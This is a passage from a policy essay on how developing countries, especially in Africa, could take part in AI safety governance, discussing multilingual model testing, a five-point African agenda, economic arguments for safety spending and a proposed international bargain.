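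Government institutes have moved beyond promises to testing models together. Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise with partners that included Kenya, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and automated grading did not always agree with human reviewers. A country that relied on automated grading could therefore get false results in the languages it most needs to test.

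Kenya took part in the exercise without a safety institute, which suggests that a government can contribute language expertise well before it has a large technical staff. But the exercise mostly covered everyday harms, and it was easy to arrange because anyone can download an open-weight model. Testing a closed model before release requires the company's permission.

### The African agenda, point by point

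In 2025, Segun and colleagues set out a five-point plan for Africa. They define AI safety broadly, as protection against significant threats to people and the environment, so the plan covers lost jobs and election interference as well as advanced models.

| Proposal | Closest steps so far |
|---|---|
| Policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first | Some national work, such as the drafting of Kenya's AI policy; Kenya's health insurance model shows how far practice can fall short |
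| An African AI Safety Institute | A donor-funded research hub on AI safety, peace and security; a regional institute was still only a proposal in 2026 |
| Public AI literacy and awareness | Training in national strategies and in the African Union's; in 2025 about half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI |
| An early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages | AfriGuard's tests in ten languages; Morocco's call in April 2026 for African early warning |
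| An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security | Roughly yearly meetings on AI at the Peace and Security Council, which cover peace and security more than technical safety |

Many people took these steps, and most of the steps would probably have happened without the plan. AfriGuard is a research project, for example, and the African Union had already proposed an annual conference on AI safety in its 2024 strategy. The plan has some influence through its authors. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, now sits on the Scientific Panel, and another works for IDRC, which helps fund the research hub.

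The early warning system is the most useful of the five proposals for both safety and development. If native speakers in 25 languages regularly tested new models, a health ministry would learn which ones mistranslate medical terms, and security officials would learn where safeguards are weakest. Testers would have to repeat the tests for every major release, so the system needs a permanent budget. Project grants, which pay for most of this work, usually end after a few years.

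It is easy to announce an AI literacy programme but hard to judge whether it works. The Panel found that existing programmes are narrow and that few have had a robust independent evaluation. A campaign that taught people only how to use a chatbot would help adoption but do very little for safety.

The proposed institute would have to choose its priorities as soon as it opened. Its African funders would probably want it to audit the systems their ministries buy, whereas donors worried about severe risk might prefer work on frontier models. It could not do both well with a staff of twenty. The broad definition of safety helps the institute win support but gives its director little guidance on what to leave out.

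### Does safety pay for itself?

Another approach is to persuade governments that safety is part of development rather than a cost to it. In their Brookings article *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) draw on three main cases to argue that safety spending prevents expensive failures, builds public trust and attracts investors.

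The strongest example is a ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022, in which criminals locked the systems of more than 20 government agencies. It cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output, almost half of the 5% that Ireri and colleagues use as their threshold for a catastrophe. Better defences would clearly have been worth a lot. But this was an ordinary cyberattack with ordinary remedies, such as backups and software updates, so it supports spending on domestic security more than testing frontier models in California.

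The article also puts the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of the continent's GDP, or $4.12 billion. These figures cannot both be right. Africa's GDP was then about $2.7 trillion, so 10% would have been $270 billion, while $4.12 billion is about 0.15%. The smaller sum is still large, but it makes the argument much less dramatic.

M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, is their example of trust. They argue that strong institutional backing and security reassured customers and made wide adoption possible. That is plausible, since people are unlikely to keep savings where they expect to lose them. However, people who favour light regulation point out that Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a specific law on mobile money and wrote detailed rules later. The case supports building a secure product, but it doesn't show how much a government should require before launch.

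The third case is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced electricity. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute this failure to ignoring local risks. Corruption allegations and the Chernobyl disaster also contributed, so better safety planning might not have saved the plant.

Three cases chosen to illustrate a point cannot show that safety spending generally raises growth. A better study would compare similar countries, or similar hospitals in one country, that bought the same AI system, some with independent testing and some without. It would measure how many people were using the system after two years and how much its failures cost. Finance ministries would find such a result easier to use than an analogy with a power station.

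The argument also applies much better to some risks than to others. A bank that prevents fraud keeps the money it would have lost, but a country that helps prevent an engineered pandemic protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Because its own return may not cover its costs, others have to contribute to preventing risks like this.

### What developing countries could trade

Abungu, Malonza and Adan argued in 2023 that countries such as India and Singapore, and some coalitions of developing countries, could have considerable influence over rules on catastrophic AI risk. They based most of the argument on how companies build and use advanced models. Companies want India's users and engineers, for instance. They based the rest on developing countries' role in earlier international rules, such as the nuclear treaty that Latin American governments wrote before the great powers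 finished theirs.

Singapore has since used its position much as they hoped, by leading joint tests. India has mostly used its leverage as host of the New Delhi summit to seek investment, chips and diplomatic standing.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has published two proposals for combining safety and inclusion in one system. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) has a chapter on each and proposes a UN-centred system in which all countries have an equal chance to develop AI and a place in its governance. It also criticises export controls. All the writers came from Chinese institutions, although one of the two leaders works at Cambridge and the contributors include experts from Brazil, Sri Lanka and an Arab technology organisation.

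The later proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. It asks governments to coordinate model evaluations, verification of safety promises, incident reporting, oversight of agents and open models, and capacity-building. It would assign responsibility according to each organisation's actual control over a model or its uses. This would put most duties on frontier companies without having to classify countries as rich or poor.

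The conference also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting serious incidents and near misses. Most were better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. A treaty that required such reporting arrangements of all 193 UN members would therefore immediately put many of them in breach.

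### The bargain these attempts imply

Together, these proposals suggest an exchange in which developing countries would support safeguards on frontier AI and, in return, get access to the technology and a vote on the rules. No government has proposed the whole exchange, but its parts are fairly clear.

| Party | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| States that host frontier companies | Laws on testing and incident reporting; money and computing; a shared vote on thresholds | Wider support for the rules, and fewer places where a company could avoid them |
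| Frontier companies | Access for outside testers; incident reports; better safeguards in more languages | More consistent rules, and buyers who trust tested models |
| Developing countries | Votes for frontier rules; a refusal to buy untested models or host unsupervised training; local testing | Funds, skills and computing; access that a supplier cannot end at will; a part in decisions |

The exchange is uneven, because most developing countries would be giving political support and control over their own purchases, which are easy for them to offer and may not get them much in return. A country with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, has more to offer because it could refuse to host a dangerous training run. Having a vote on the thresholds also matters, because Pakistan's condition that pacing must not become gatekeeping would be hard to meet if the same few governments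 still set them.

The timing of payment matters as much as the amount. A country that ratifies a permanent treaty cannot easily withdraw, while a donor can stop paying the following year. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had a similar problem after 1995. Paying in instalments would reduce this risk. Suppose donors promised the $3 billion that Guterres wants for his fund in five yearly payments of $600 million, and developing countries renewed their commitments after each payment. If the donors stopped after two payments, the developing countries would have received $1.2 billion and would have no obligations for the other three years.

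Someone also has to check each part of the exchange. Access is the easiest to check, because hospital staff know within minutes when a model stops working. Money is harder, as the long argument over climate finance showed, so the parties would have to agree beforehand whether loans and free computing credits count. Safety is the hardest, because the institutes that could test frontier models are mostly in rich countries. Regional institutes could join them, but only if companies or their governments let foreign testers examine models before release.

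If states failed to pay, developing countries could respond by withdrawing their support for frontier testing, but weaker testing would put their own people at risk too. It would be safer to withhold something else that the defaulting states want, such as sites for data centres or government contracts.

Access can also fail suddenly. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. A clinic can't depend on promised access if one official can end it overnight. One compromise would be to keep a less capable open-weight model on local machines as a backup and offer the most powerful systems only under supervision.

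If a developing country broke the deal, for instance by hosting an untested training run, its partners would be tempted to cut off all its access. That would punish patients and students for a decision made by a minister and a foreign company. Stopping the supply of chips to the data centre involved would be fairer and probably more effective.

The exchange could disappoint even if everyone kept their promises. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a global fund which relies on large technology companies for computing, models and training could deepen the dependence it is meant to remedy. A government might have a new data centre but still need American chips, cloud services and models to run it. Cash that countries could spend with any supplier would reduce this danger, though companies are more likely to donate their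 own products.

For now, the larger problem is that nobody can deliver every part of a deal that combines safety and inclusion. The US government rejects global AI governance, and the Chinese government does not publicly ask its partners for safety commitments. European governments are more interested in such a deal and could pay for testing centres, but they cannot guarantee access to American models.

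A much smaller exchange would be possible without any of these governments. An African testing centre could offer a company well-made tests and native speakers for 25 languages. In return, the company would pay for the work, let the centre examine each model before release, and fix the worst failures. The centre could rerun its tests on the public version to check whether the company had fixed them. If the company ended the arrangement, the centre would keep its staff and tests and could publish the results.
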